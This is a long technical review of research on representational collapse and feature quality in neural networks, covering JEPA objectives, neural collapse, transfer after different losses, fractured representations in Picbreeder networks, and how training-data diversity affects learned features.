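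Das and Chaudhari (2026) report in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that the network does not reach the Gaussian target, despite its good results. They attribute this to SIGReg being too weak in practice and to the prediction loss counteracting it. The prediction loss links a vector's length to its direction, whereas the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian. Their replacement constrains the distribution of lengths and the distribution of directions without requiring the two to be independent. On ImageNet, it matched LeJEPA's accuracy in 4.7 times fewer epochs. Preventing collapse therefore does not require the exact distribution that is optimal for unknown tasks.

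### Collapse from examples that cannot fit

The agreement objective allows collapse on any dataset, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) suggest in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* that the data can determine whether training leads to it. They replace a classifier's fixed labels with learned label vectors and train the network to bring each image's vector close to its label's vector. Collapse satisfies this objective perfectly too. In experiments on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then began to fall as the label vectors moved closer together.

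To find the cause, they removed the network and let every example have its own freely adjustable vector. Let uᵢₐ be the vector of example a in class i, and vᵢ the vector of that class's label. The loss is

½ Σᵢ Σₐ ‖uᵢₐ − vᵢ‖²

If each example belongs to exactly one class, the classes do not interact. With N examples per class, label i ends at (Nūᵢ + vᵢ)/(N + 1), where ūᵢ is the initial average of its examples and vᵢ is its own initial position. Random initial differences between classes therefore survive, although they may become small. Collapse would also give zero loss, but gradient descent reaches another zero-loss solution first.

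They then add what physicists call frustration, meaning constraints that the system cannot satisfy together. A fraction r of the examples must match every label at once, like photographs too dark for anyone to tell a fox from a badger. At equilibrium these examples sit at the average of all labels, v̄, and each label must satisfy

vᵢ = (1 − r)vᵢ + r v̄

For any r above zero, this gives vᵢ = v̄, so all the labels coincide. This collapsed solution only ties with the useful ones on clean data, but here it is strictly better because it removes the error that separated labels leave on the ambiguous examples.

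Collapse is slow when few examples are ambiguous. The model fits individual examples at a rate γ, while the labels merge at a rate of about γr, which is twenty times slower if r is 0.05. This matches the early rise and later fall in accuracy. A short training run could therefore show no sign of a problem even though its only equilibrium is collapse.

Adding both a linear projection and a stop-gradient creates other equilibria, in which the labels can stay apart along some directions. With the projection alone, collapse remains the only equilibrium. In a test with two classes and a linear network, the version with the stop-gradient kept the labels apart and reached an accuracy close to 1 − r, the best possible given the corrupted examples.

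The claim that collapse requires frustration is exact only for freely adjustable vectors. In the linear network without stop-gradient, the label vectors moved closer together even at r = 0, because the network could not place every example exactly on its label and could reduce the remaining error by shrinking all the vectors. That shrinkage preserves their relative positions, so it need not affect classification. Frustration also depends on the model as well as the data. Yao and colleagues include limited model capacity among its causes, so a larger network might fit an example that causes frustration in a small one.

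### Does target diversity rule out collapse?

A theorem by Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, appears to give a general answer. Variational JEPA, or VJEPA, encodes the visible part of an input as Z_C and predicts a probability distribution for Z_T, the representation of a hidden part. A second encoder, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's, produces a distribution q for Z_T. The loss is

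L = E[−ln p(Z_T | Z_C, ξ)] + β E[KL(q(Z_T | x_T) ‖ p(Z_T))]

where E is an average over the data, ξ gives the position of the hidden part x_T, β is a weight, and KL measures how far q is from a fixed distribution such as a standard Gaussian.

According to the theorem, the context encoder cannot be constant at a global optimum if the target encoder gives different distributions for at least two hidden parts and the predictor can make different predictions for different contexts. In the proof, a constant context forces the predictor to use one distribution for every hidden part at a given position. Its lowest possible loss then exceeds the average entropy of the individual target distributions by the mutual information between Z_T and x_T, which is positive because the target distributions differ.

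The first condition concerns the target encoder's outputs, not the variety of the raw data. If the context encoder became constant, the target encoder would eventually follow, because its weights are an average of the context encoder's past weights. The theorem therefore assumes that half of the system has not collapsed. The KL term does not enforce this assumption, since it is lowest when the target encoder returns the same fixed distribution for every input. The comparison also requires that the visible part help predict the hidden part. If the two were unrelated, a constant context encoder would predict the hidden part equally well. Even where the theorem applies, it excludes only complete collapse of the context encoder, so a network that distinguished only day from night would satisfy it.

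Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, describe how the ordinary JEPA loss could cause the target encoder to lose its diversity. This loss is the squared distance between a single predicted vector and the target, so the best prediction is the average of the possible targets, and the remaining loss is their variance. Suppose the hidden word in "the ___ slept in its burrow" is equally likely to be "fox" or "badger", and the encoder represents these as +1 and −1. The best prediction is 0, with a squared error of 1. The encoder could eliminate this error by representing both words as 0, but it would then lose the distinction between them. Dinh and Vo argue that images create less pressure to discard such distinctions because the surrounding pixels usually narrow down what a hidden patch can contain.

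The proofs show that an image model with a constant context encoder incurs some loss if the target representations vary, and that a text model can reach zero loss by sorting inputs into a few coarse groups. Both results would apply to text and images alike. The two differ in how much the network reduces its loss by merging alternatives.

To test the argument, they trained an image model on 100,000 ImageNet images and a text model on 100,000 sentences. On held-out text, effective rank eventually fell from about 4.66 early in training to 1.57. In a separate comparison, they trained several text models on three million sentences and tested their frozen representations. The text JEPA scored 50.0% on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, which is chance. BERT, which predicts the missing words themselves, scored 81.9%.

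The text model clearly failed, but the cause is less certain. The image model's effective rank was only about 4.7 to 4.85, so the two models looked similar until the text model became unstable. The text model's rank then rose to around 500 on the training sentences but collapsed on held-out sentences. Merging plausible words should have lowered both ranks. Dinh and Vo attribute the gap between training and held-out ranks to memorisation of noise, which would make the failure partly overfitting. The text and image models also used different architectures and masking methods.

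Dinh and Vo ran a better-controlled comparison using BYOL, an earlier method that also uses a slowly moving target encoder. They trained it on text with two kinds of distortion. When they hid 15–20% of the words in both views, it scored 50.2% on the film reviews. When they left one view intact and replaced 15–20% of the words in the other with plausible alternatives, it scored 61.8%. The method and source text were the same, so the difference comes from how the views were made, as expected from the argument about ambiguity.

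The two papers are consistent, because Huang assumes diverse targets and Dinh and Vo explain how training might remove them. Predicting a distribution would not eliminate the incentive to discard information either. A predictor that gave "fox" and "badger" a probability of 0.5 each would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and an encoder that merged them could still reduce the loss by that amount. BERT can't reduce its loss this way because its targets are the actual words, which training cannot change.

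### How much depends on the data

When a network learns both the prediction and the target, and the loss measures only their agreement, the network can minimise the loss on any dataset by giving every input the same output. Negative examples, VICReg's penalties and SIGReg all penalise this constant solution. Without such a term, the data affect how much the network gains by discarding a distinction. The gain is large when views of one photograph differ more than separate photographs do, when some examples fit several labels, or when a context has several plausible completions. Architecture and optimisation also matter, since stop-gradient can prevent a collapse that the loss permits, and stacked layers can leave useful directions undeveloped.

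These experiments support the narrow-data hypothesis only indirectly. They changed the distortions, the ambiguity of the examples or the type of data, but none compared a varied and a narrow set of photographs under the same objective. Jing and colleagues' equation does predict that narrow data would have an effect. If coat colour has a variance of 1 across many species and recolouring adds 0.5, the network's weights on colour grow. In a collection of similar-looking foxes, where the variance might be 0.2, the same recolouring would make those weights shrink. The prediction comes from a one-layer linear network, and their simulation varied the strength of the augmentation while keeping the data fixed.

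## Does optimising for one fixed goal cost a model features useful for others?

Neural collapse is the end state in which a classifier gives every member of a class, such as every fox, the same final-layer vector. This does no harm while the task is to tell foxes from badgers, but it may when someone later reuses the network for a distinction outside the labels, such as telling cubs from adults.

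### Why a label-only loss pulls a class together

The cross-entropy loss depends on the final-layer vector h only through the scores Wh + b. If two foxes differ in a way that leaves every score unchanged, the loss is the same whether or not the network keeps the difference. If the difference does affect the scores, keeping it usually raises the loss. Suppose there are only two species, and let the margin m be a photograph's fox score minus its badger score. The loss on a fox is then ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Two foxes with margins of 1 and 3 have losses of about 0.313 and 0.049, an average of 0.181. If both had the average margin of 2, each would have a loss of about 0.127. More generally, cross-entropy is a convex function of h, so for a fixed classifier, moving every fox to the foxes' average vector never raises the total loss.

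Theoretical models of neural collapse often add a penalty on the squared length of the feature vectors. This penalty also favours removing differences between vectors that don't affect the scores, because replacing several different vectors with their average reduces their mean squared length.

The equal spacing of the class means also removes information about which species resemble each other from the final layer. In the end state, the mean for foxes is exactly as far from the mean for wolves as from the mean for otters.

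These arguments assume that the network can place each photograph's vector anywhere. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, point out that under this assumption the loss doesn't depend on the photographs, so the theory predicts the same collapse whatever the animals look like. A real network has to compute its vectors from pixels, and how much information it loses has to be measured by experiment.

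### Nine losses, one set of labels

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how the training objective affects feature transfer in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on the same ImageNet images and labels with nine objectives, tuning each objective's settings separately and running each one eight times. They then trained linear probes on the final-layer vectors for eight other datasets, including car models, flowers, food and pet breeds.

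The table gives results for six of the nine losses. Softmax cross-entropy is the standard loss. Label smoothing trains the model towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class, the logit penalty discourages large scores, and cosine softmax computes scores from angles alone. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and squared error trains each score towards a target number.

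| Objective | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation | Cars, frozen network (%) | Pets, frozen network (%) | Cars, after full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 91.2 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.427 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 91.8 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 91.2 |
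| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 91.4 |

Every alternative loss except squared error beat the ordinary loss on ImageNet by a statistically significant margin, but the ordinary loss gave the best frozen features for most of the other datasets. For example, cosine softmax scored 0.9 points higher than the ordinary loss on ImageNet but 23.6 points lower on cars.

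Class separation is 1 minus the ratio of the average cosine distance between images of the same class to the average cosine distance between all images. It is 0 if a class is as spread out as the whole dataset and 1 if all its vectors point the same way. All the alternative objectives produced more class separation than the ordinary loss, and objectives that produced more of it tended to have lower average accuracy on the other datasets (rank correlation −0.93).

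The nine losses differ in many ways, so this correlation could have other causes. A second experiment changed only the temperature, τ, in cosine softmax. This loss gives each class a score of cos θ/τ plus an offset, where θ is the angle between the image's vector and the class's weight vector. Suppose an image lies at 60° to the weight vector of its own class and at right angles to the other 999, and ignore the offsets. At τ = 0.01, the correct class leads by 0.5/0.01 = 50, and the loss is practically zero. At τ = 0.08, the lead is only 6.25 and the loss is about 1.07, so training keeps pulling the image's vector towards that of its class.

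Kornblith and colleagues found that raising τ from 0.01 to 0.04 increased class separation from 0.236 to 0.562. ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.9% to 77.6%, but accuracy on cars fell from 62.9% to 45.1%. Raising τ again to 0.08 increased class separation to 0.770, and accuracy on cars fell another 19.4 points with no gain on ImageNet. This is good evidence that the features became less useful because they were pulled towards their class, not because of some side effect of an unusual loss.

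Tight classes help when the later task uses the same classes. When Kornblith and colleagues discarded the ImageNet classifier and trained a new one on only 40,000 images, the networks with greater class separation did better. The pet results fit this pattern, since 25 of the dataset's 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. The researchers describe the networks as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images.

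### How deep the damage goes

Centred kernel alignment showed that corresponding layers had similar representations whatever the loss, except in roughly the last third of the network. Full fine-tuning, which lets every layer change, almost entirely removed the difference on cars, as the last column of the table shows. But on SUN397, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes, cosine softmax still reached only 56.9% after fine-tuning, compared with 63.4% for the ordinary loss.

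The recovery after fine-tuning could mean that the earlier layers kept the information or that the network relearned it from the new data. The similarity of the earlier layers favours the first explanation, but fine-tuned accuracy alone can't distinguish between them. In either case, the choice of loss mattered little for fine-tuning the whole network but a great deal for storing and reusing the final-layer vectors.

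The experiment also provides little evidence about ordinary distribution shift. When the classes stayed the same and only the images changed, the losses differed much less than they did on new classes. For example, a network that has merged fox cubs with adult foxes may still recognise a fox in a meadow.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of withholding credit. All nine objectives score only the same labels, so they are equally rigid in that sense, and the ordinary loss still preserved a good deal of unscored information. The objectives differed in how strongly they pulled members of a class together. Testing the effect of credit itself would require changing the labels.

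### Fine structure inside a collapsed class

Yang and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained networks on the five merged labels. The loss did not reward the networks for telling aeroplanes from dogs.

By the standard measure, neural collapse set in. That measure is

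NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C

where Σ_W is the covariance of the vectors around their own class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, † marks the pseudo-inverse, and C is the number of classes. It compares the size of the differences within classes to the size of the differences between them. Size is not the same as information, though. Suppose two classes have means at +1 and −1 on a line, and that each consists of two subclasses, one 0.1 above the class mean and one 0.1 below. NC1 is then only 0.005, but a threshold at the class mean separates the subclasses perfectly.

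Early in training, a ResNet-18 trained on photographs whose ten original classes had been merged into five still grouped them by the original ten. Later it drew them into five clusters, but each of these still consisted of two smaller ones, even after 1,000 passes through the data. Yang and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm inside each merged class to recover two groups, then trained a linear classifier on the groups. It identified the ten original classes in the test set with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. Using the true number of classes and the most favourable matching of clusters to class names helped the procedure, but the network must still have kept information that distinguished the original classes.

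The network therefore kept the distinction even though it got no credit for it. One reason may be that aeroplanes and dogs look so different that a network needs separate features to recognise each, and some trace of those features reaches the last layer. Yang and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-100 with its 20 official groups, which put similar things together. In that network's representation, bicycles were mixed up with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but buses, pickup trucks and trains stayed apart from the two-wheelers. The difference between fox cubs and adult foxes is more like the difference between crabs and lobsters than the one between aeroplanes and dogs, so it is the kind most at risk of being lost.

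The fine structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet architectures but not in VGG, and some learning rates and weight penalties preserved it better than others. A low NC1 is therefore a poor guide to what a final layer has lost, and a probe for the distinction of interest is more informative.

### Collapse in one layer, variety in another

If tight classes help with one task and hurt another, a developer could try to make them tight in some layers and loose in others. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) describes a network built this way, intended both to transfer to new classes and to detect images that belong to none of the training classes. Tight clusters help detection because they leave empty space between the classes, where an unfamiliar image can stand out.

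The main body of the network, the encoder, has an added loss that works against collapse:

L = −(1/N) Σₙ ln(distance from vector n to its nearest neighbour in the batch)

Harun and colleagues first scale every vector to length 1, so the network cannot lower this loss term by making the vectors longer. Two vectors that nearly coincide make the loss very large, which keeps the members of a class from merging. The encoder is followed by a small projector, whose weights are fixed in advance in the evenly spaced arrangement that neural collapse would produce. They use the encoder's vectors for transfer and the full network for classification and detection.

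They trained three architectures on 100 ImageNet classes and tested each on eight other datasets. The detection error below is the share of unfamiliar images that the network classifies as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

| Network | Transfer error, ordinary → modified (%) | Detection error, ordinary → modified (%) | Error on the training classes, ordinary → modified (%) |
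|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 49.54 → 41.85 | 94.92 → 65.10 | 12.18 → 12.62 |
| ResNet18 | 49.42 → 47.72 | 97.40 → 69.70 | 15.38 → 16.14 |
| ViT-T | 52.68 → 52.63 | 90.17 → 83.16 | 31.78 → 32.04 |

In all three networks, transfer error was clearly lower from the encoder, and detection error was clearly lower from the more collapsed projector. In VGG17, for instance, transfer error was 41.85% from the encoder and 66.36% from the projector, while detection error was 87.62% from the encoder and 65.10% from the projector. Detection improved over an ordinary network in all three, but transfer improved substantially only in VGG17 and hardly at all in ViT-T, a small vision transformer.

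Even the VGG17 gain had more than one cause. The modified network also replaces batch normalisation with a method that does not depend on the other images in the batch. When Harun and colleagues kept batch normalisation but made the other changes, transfer error was 51.96%, slightly worse than in the ordinary network. Batch normalisation also left the encoder more collapsed, which fits their account, but the anti-collapse loss was not sufficient by itself to improve transfer. Their earlier work found that the training data matter too, including the number of classes and the use of augmentation.

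### One picture, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) hypothesise in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that training towards a specific objective tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for the left side of a face and another for the right. It is entangled if mechanisms for unrelated things interfere, so that changing someone's hair colour also alters the trees in the background. The ideal is the opposite, a unified factored representation, in which each concept has one mechanism and the mechanisms don't interfere with each other.

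Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008 where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture. It took a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and returned the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made the next generation by mutating the networks' weights and occasionally adding neurons or connections. The site set no target, and visitors followed whatever interested them. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

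Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network into an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They gave a copy of it new random weights and trained the copy by gradient descent to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. The two pictures look identical. Since the only inputs are positions, each neuron's activations across all positions also form a picture, which shows everything that neuron does.

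The pictures of the evolved network show left–right symmetry from the early layers onward, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the two sides become symmetric only at the output, and many neurons show fine, irregular patterns that resemble no part of a skull.

The researchers then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the gradient-trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull and nearly always broke its symmetry. The researchers chose examples to show both networks at their best and published the complete set. The contrast remained when they perturbed the weights in random directions and when they used principal component analysis to look for equally tidy features in the gradient-trained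 network along directions that match no single neuron.

Pixel error does not reward a network for drawing both eye sockets with one mechanism, just as a species label does not reward it for separating cubs from adults. Two networks that produce the same picture have the same loss, so the course of training determines which one results. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which features developed. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry long before the skull itself, and everything later built on it. Gradient descent fitted both halves of the picture at once, without having to connect them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the related theoretical point that two representations can agree on all observed data and still predict different effects from an intervention.

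The gradient-trained skull network has far more distinct internal patterns than it needs, while the evolved one has only 24. The fractured, gradient-trained network could well score higher on a count of directions such as effective rank. If the hypothesis is right, a fixed goal can harm a representation by leaving it with too many unrelated parts. This differs from representational collapse in the sense of lost distinctions, which leaves a representation with too few features.

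### Is the fixed target to blame?

The two skull networks differ in more than whether they had a target. One evolved from a simpler network, while the other was trained by gradient descent and had its final size from the start. People, who like symmetry, also steered the evolved network. Any of these differences might explain its tidier representation.

Kumar and colleagues offer some evidence that gradient descent is not the only cause of fractured representations. In a 2011 experiment, Woolley and Stanley used the evolutionary algorithm NEAT to evolve networks towards target images from Picbreeder. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than those people had originally bred by choosing images. This suggests that the target played a role, but a larger network is only an indirect sign of a fractured one, and the experiment removed human selection at the same time as it added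 the target.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of people, to separate the effect of human taste from that of having no goal. The models chose which images to breed, published their favourites to a shared archive and rated each other's work, again with no target. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a skull that evolved this way changed smoothly when the researchers perturbed its network. It was less fractured than a gradient-trained skull, but its features were less cleanly separated than those of the human-bred one. Direct human selection is therefore not essential, though human taste may still have played a part, because vision-language models learn from pictures and captions that people made.

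Architecture also matters. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the fixed target and gradient descent but changed the network. When they preserved an evolved network's sparse wiring and retrained its other weights from random values, some intermediate patterns became symmetric. They also started from a dense network and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric parts.

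Do and colleagues scored the results by perturbing each remaining weight and having a vision-language model judge whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights that pass this test. Three standard pruning methods scored zero with the same number of weights, so sparsity was not enough and the network also needed the right wiring. It needed the right depth too, since the score peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture. A fixed target is therefore compatible with a partly unified representation, though the researchers never recovered one as good as the evolved original.

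Two of the four people behind the original hypothesis, Lehman and Stanley, have since helped to show that a change to the loss can have a similar effect. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a second network alongside the first. The second is an autoencoder, which squeezes its input through a narrow bottleneck and tries to reconstruct it. Its input is the first network's activations, and the first network minimises

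L = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

Regular patterns are easier to reconstruct from a few numbers, so the extra term favours them. The researchers rescale the activations to a fixed variance, which stops the network from lowering the error by shrinking them. They also update the autoencoder only on the activations it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it would learn to reconstruct the irregular ones too, and the extra term would gradually lose its effect on the first network.

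On a Picbreeder butterfly, successful runs produced more symmetric internal patterns than ordinary training did, but the results varied with the random starting weights, and the regularised networks reproduced the butterfly's small body slightly less well. Sheppard and colleagues therefore added a test with a numerical outcome. They trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97. On this task, networks often fit the training problems quickly but solve the unseen ones only much later, a delay known as grokking. The median run took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on unseen problems with weight decay alone, and 8,000 with the best version of the extra term.

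That version regularised the transformer's attention weights. The version closest to the butterfly experiment, which regularised the activity of individual neurons, took 48,000 steps with weight decay and succeeded in only one of eight runs without it. The speed-up is also measured in steps, not computing time, which the second network increases. Still, the task was fixed throughout, so representations can become more regular without open-ended search.

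The extra term works by compression, with a bottleneck of just two numbers in the division experiments. Greater regularity helped the transformer solve unseen problems of the same kind, much as more tightly clustered classes helped Kornblith and colleagues' networks on ImageNet. Neither gain implies better transfer to a different task, and in the ImageNet experiments compression made transfer worse.

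### Searching without a goal

Kumar and colleagues suggest open-ended search as an alternative to fixed objectives. It has no final goal, but keeps an archive of interesting finds and builds on any of them. Early finds that lend themselves to variation, like symmetry, then have many descendants, so regularities can become the basis of later work. They acknowledge that no established method combines this with gradient descent for large models. Open-ended search is also difficult to use in practice because developers usually want particular abilities, and Picbreeder users could not have produced a particular image, such as a skull, on demand.

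Removing the target does not guarantee varied results, either. Earle and colleagues ran their agents for 2,000 sessions at a time and found archives full of minor variations on the same few forms. The default agents scored 0.696 on a measure of how widely the pictures' captions differed in meaning, compared with 0.692 for purely random choices and 0.730 for the human archive. Giving the agents 1,000 different personalities raised the score to 0.734, but noisy, uninterpretable patterns made up 10–20% of the archives with many personalities and seem to have inflated the score. The pictures in the human archive were still sharper and more recognisable.

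### From one skull to large models

Scale is the hardest objection to answer. Each Picbreeder network is tiny and draws one picture, and its training data cover every input it will ever receive. Kumar and colleagues reply that the picture stands for a model's entire behaviour, with each pixel as one question and answer. But the analogy is incomplete, because a network that has to draw only one skull gains nothing from a general rule about skulls, whereas one that had to draw thousands might find symmetry the simplest solution. They raise this possibility and leave the experiment to future work. They argue that data will always be sparse at the edge of human knowledge, so fractures could persist there even if they disappear elsewhere.

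Much of Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is behavioural. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. GPT-3's failure shows that the kind of object affected the answer, but not whether the model had two mechanisms for addition or one unreliable one. Kumar and colleagues add that the fracture may remain in GPT-4 despite its success, because the gradient-trained skull also looks perfect from the outside. By that reasoning, failures support the hypothesis but successes don't weaken it, so only evidence from inside the models could settle the question. They cite some internal evidence, including a study of a model trained on the board game Othello, which had learned many narrow rules for particular squares when a few general ones would have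 been enough.

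## Does a narrow training distribution produce fewer or poorer features?

Training on varied data may push a network towards general rules. One version of this idea is the diversity hypothesis, which interpretability researchers proposed in 2020 after studying a network that played CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. They suggested that features people can interpret tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data vary enough at that level.

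The argument for the "only if" half is that a network that plays the same few levels repeatedly can memorise them, so training doesn't favour features that would work on other levels. The researchers are less confident in the "if" half, since a feature also has to be relevant to the task.

CoinRun generates the layout of each level at random but builds every level from the same small set of objects. The network had five convolutional layers, and interpretable features appeared mainly in the third, which located objects such as buzzsaws and coins. Earlier layers seemed to contain memorised patterns of colour, and later ones mixed objects in ways that were hard to decipher. The interpretable features therefore appeared mainly at the level of abstraction where the game varied, which was the arrangement of objects.

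These features also affected how the network played. When the researchers edited its weights to remove the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other kinds of failure barely changed in frequency. Making the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network raised that share to 32.20%, so the network must also have had other ways to detect them.

For the main test, the researchers trained two networks at each of seven levels of diversity. Two people then judged whether each of eight features from each network consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the network's estimate of success made sense.

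| Training levels | Unseen levels completed, two networks (%) | Features judged interpretable, mean (%) | Range of the four ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.8, 64.1 | 20.0 | 3.75–52.5 |
| 300 | 67.0, 67.6 | 12.8 | 6.25–22.5 |
| 1,000 | 74.9, 73.5 | 14.4 | 10–21.25 |
| 3,000 | 89.9, 90.4 | 35.0 | 23.75–45 |
| 10,000 | 97.5, 97.4 | 68.1 | 53.75–90 |
| 30,000 | 98.7, 98.9 | 84.7 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99.3, 99.4 | 83.8 | 70–96.25 |

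Every network completed more than 99% of its own training levels, so performance on those levels did not reveal the difference between networks. A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how much time remained in each, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. It still had features, but they were of little use on new levels.

The ratings are weak evidence on their own. They were subjective, and the two raters disagreed widely about one of the 100-level networks, judging 52.5% and 8.75% of its features interpretable. Nobody told the raters how many levels each network had trained on, but they could partly guess from the smoothness of its success estimates. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The researchers call the results illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven. Interpretability and generalisation are also only loosely linked in the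 table, since success on unseen levels rose by about ten points between 100 and 1,000 levels while the interpretable share did not rise.

Adding variety did not always help. The researchers retrained the network with randomly generated sprites and with noise added to the images, hoping to make the low-level features easier to visualise, but neither made a noticeable difference. They suspect that the network could still win by using simple visual shortcuts, and that diversity may matter only where the task requires a network to deal with it.

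### The tunnel

Linear probes provide a less subjective measure. In 2023, Masarczyk and colleagues trained probes on each layer of several image classifiers and found a pattern they called the tunnel effect. In the first group of layers, the extractor, probe accuracy rises from layer to layer on both the training classes and other datasets. In the remaining layers, the tunnel, accuracy on the training classes holds steady or rises slightly, but accuracy on other datasets falls. The likely cause is a form of neural collapse that begins well before the final layer.

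Those networks had learned from images of only 32 × 32 pixels, in few categories. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the tunnel also forms with more varied data. They trained 64 networks, 52 of them on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and fitted 8,604 linear probes to their layers. For each of eight other datasets, which included flowers, birds and aircraft, they computed

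performance retained = 100 × (probe accuracy at the layer before the classifier) / (probe accuracy at the best layer)

If a probe for bird species scores 60% at the ninth layer and 45% at the last layer, the network has retained 75% of its ninth-layer performance. "Out-of-distribution" here means datasets with mostly new classes, which is a bigger change than photographing the same animals with a new camera.

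To separate variety from quantity, Harun and colleagues trained one architecture on 10,000 images divided among 10, 50 or 100 classes. More classes greatly weakened the tunnel. They then kept 100 classes and raised the number of images per class from 100 to 700, which had a relatively small effect.

This comparison nearly tests the narrow-data hypothesis, but the labels changed along with the photographs. A network trained on 100 classes is rewarded for making more distinctions than one trained on 10, so its better features could come from a less rigid objective rather than more varied photographs. Yang and colleagues' experiment with merged labels separates the two explanations better. In that experiment, the network kept distinctions between very different objects even when it wasn't rewarded for them.

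Augmentation avoids this problem because it varies the images without changing the labels. In 256 matched comparisons, random cropping and horizontal flipping raised the average performance retained from 64.26% to 78.41%. That figure could rise just because the best layer got worse, so Harun and colleagues also multiplied each network's above-chance accuracy on its own classes by its above-chance accuracy on the other datasets. The product rose from 0.15 to 0.25, so the improvement was real. Strong augmentation can cause dimensional collapse in contrastive learning, but cropping and flipping were simpler distortions, and the classifier's labels were fixed.

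Architecture had effects of a similar size, so a tunnel alone is not sufficient evidence of narrow data. Among VGG networks trained on small images, removing the pooling step from the first two stages raised retained performance from 64.85% to 84.40%, a larger gain than augmentation gave. Increasing depth from 11 to 17 layers lowered retained performance from 89.19% to 69.41%.

Harun and colleagues found strong tunnels in 39 of their 64 networks and negligible ones in four. They also examined eight widely used networks that others had trained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had weak ones. The researchers propose that the extractor lengthens in proportion to the diversity of the training data until no tunnel remains. Their experiments support the claim that the extractor lengthens with diversity, but did not establish that the relation is proportional.

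The tunnel also helps with the original task. Harun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 50 classes and then on 50 others, saving its layers after each stage. When they combined the first-stage extractor with the second-stage tunnel, accuracy on the first 50 classes fell from 64.04% to 37.64% for small images. This contradicts an earlier finding on a simpler dataset that such layers could be swapped without loss. The layers that compress away information other tasks need therefore also learn to handle the training task.

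### Thresholds between memorising and generalising

Natural photographs vary in many ways at once, so the number of classes is only a rough measure of diversity. In artificial sequences, a researcher can count the sources of variation exactly.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by K Markov chains over ten symbols. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. K measures the diversity of the training data. Each chain can generate any number of sequences, so a small K does not limit the number of training examples.

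The network can predict well in two ways. It can memorise the K tables of transition probabilities, work out which chain produced the sequence, and look up the answer. Or it can estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. If the current symbol is A, and B has followed six of the last eight As, the network gives B a probability of roughly 0.75. Estimating needs a longer sequence to predict well, but it works for any chain, while memorising fails on chains that were not in the training set. Estimating is a simple case of in-context learning, in which a network adapts to its input without changing its weights.

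Gibson and colleagues describe two thresholds for K:

- Below the lower threshold, the network goes on to memorise the chains and never learns to estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence.
- Between the thresholds, it first learns to generalise and later switches to memorising.
- Above the upper threshold, it learns to generalise and continues to do so however long training lasts.

The thresholds have different causes. The time the network needs to develop the generalising mechanism does not depend on K, as long as K is above the lower threshold. That threshold therefore reflects a race between two mechanisms. The upper one seems to come from limited capacity, because the network can no longer store and retrieve so many tables reliably. As K approaches the upper threshold from below, the generalising period lengthens roughly as

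duration ∝ (upper threshold − K)⁻²

so halving the distance to the threshold makes the period about four times as long. A researcher who tested such a network only once, midway through training, could conclude that its data were diverse enough when it was about to start memorising.

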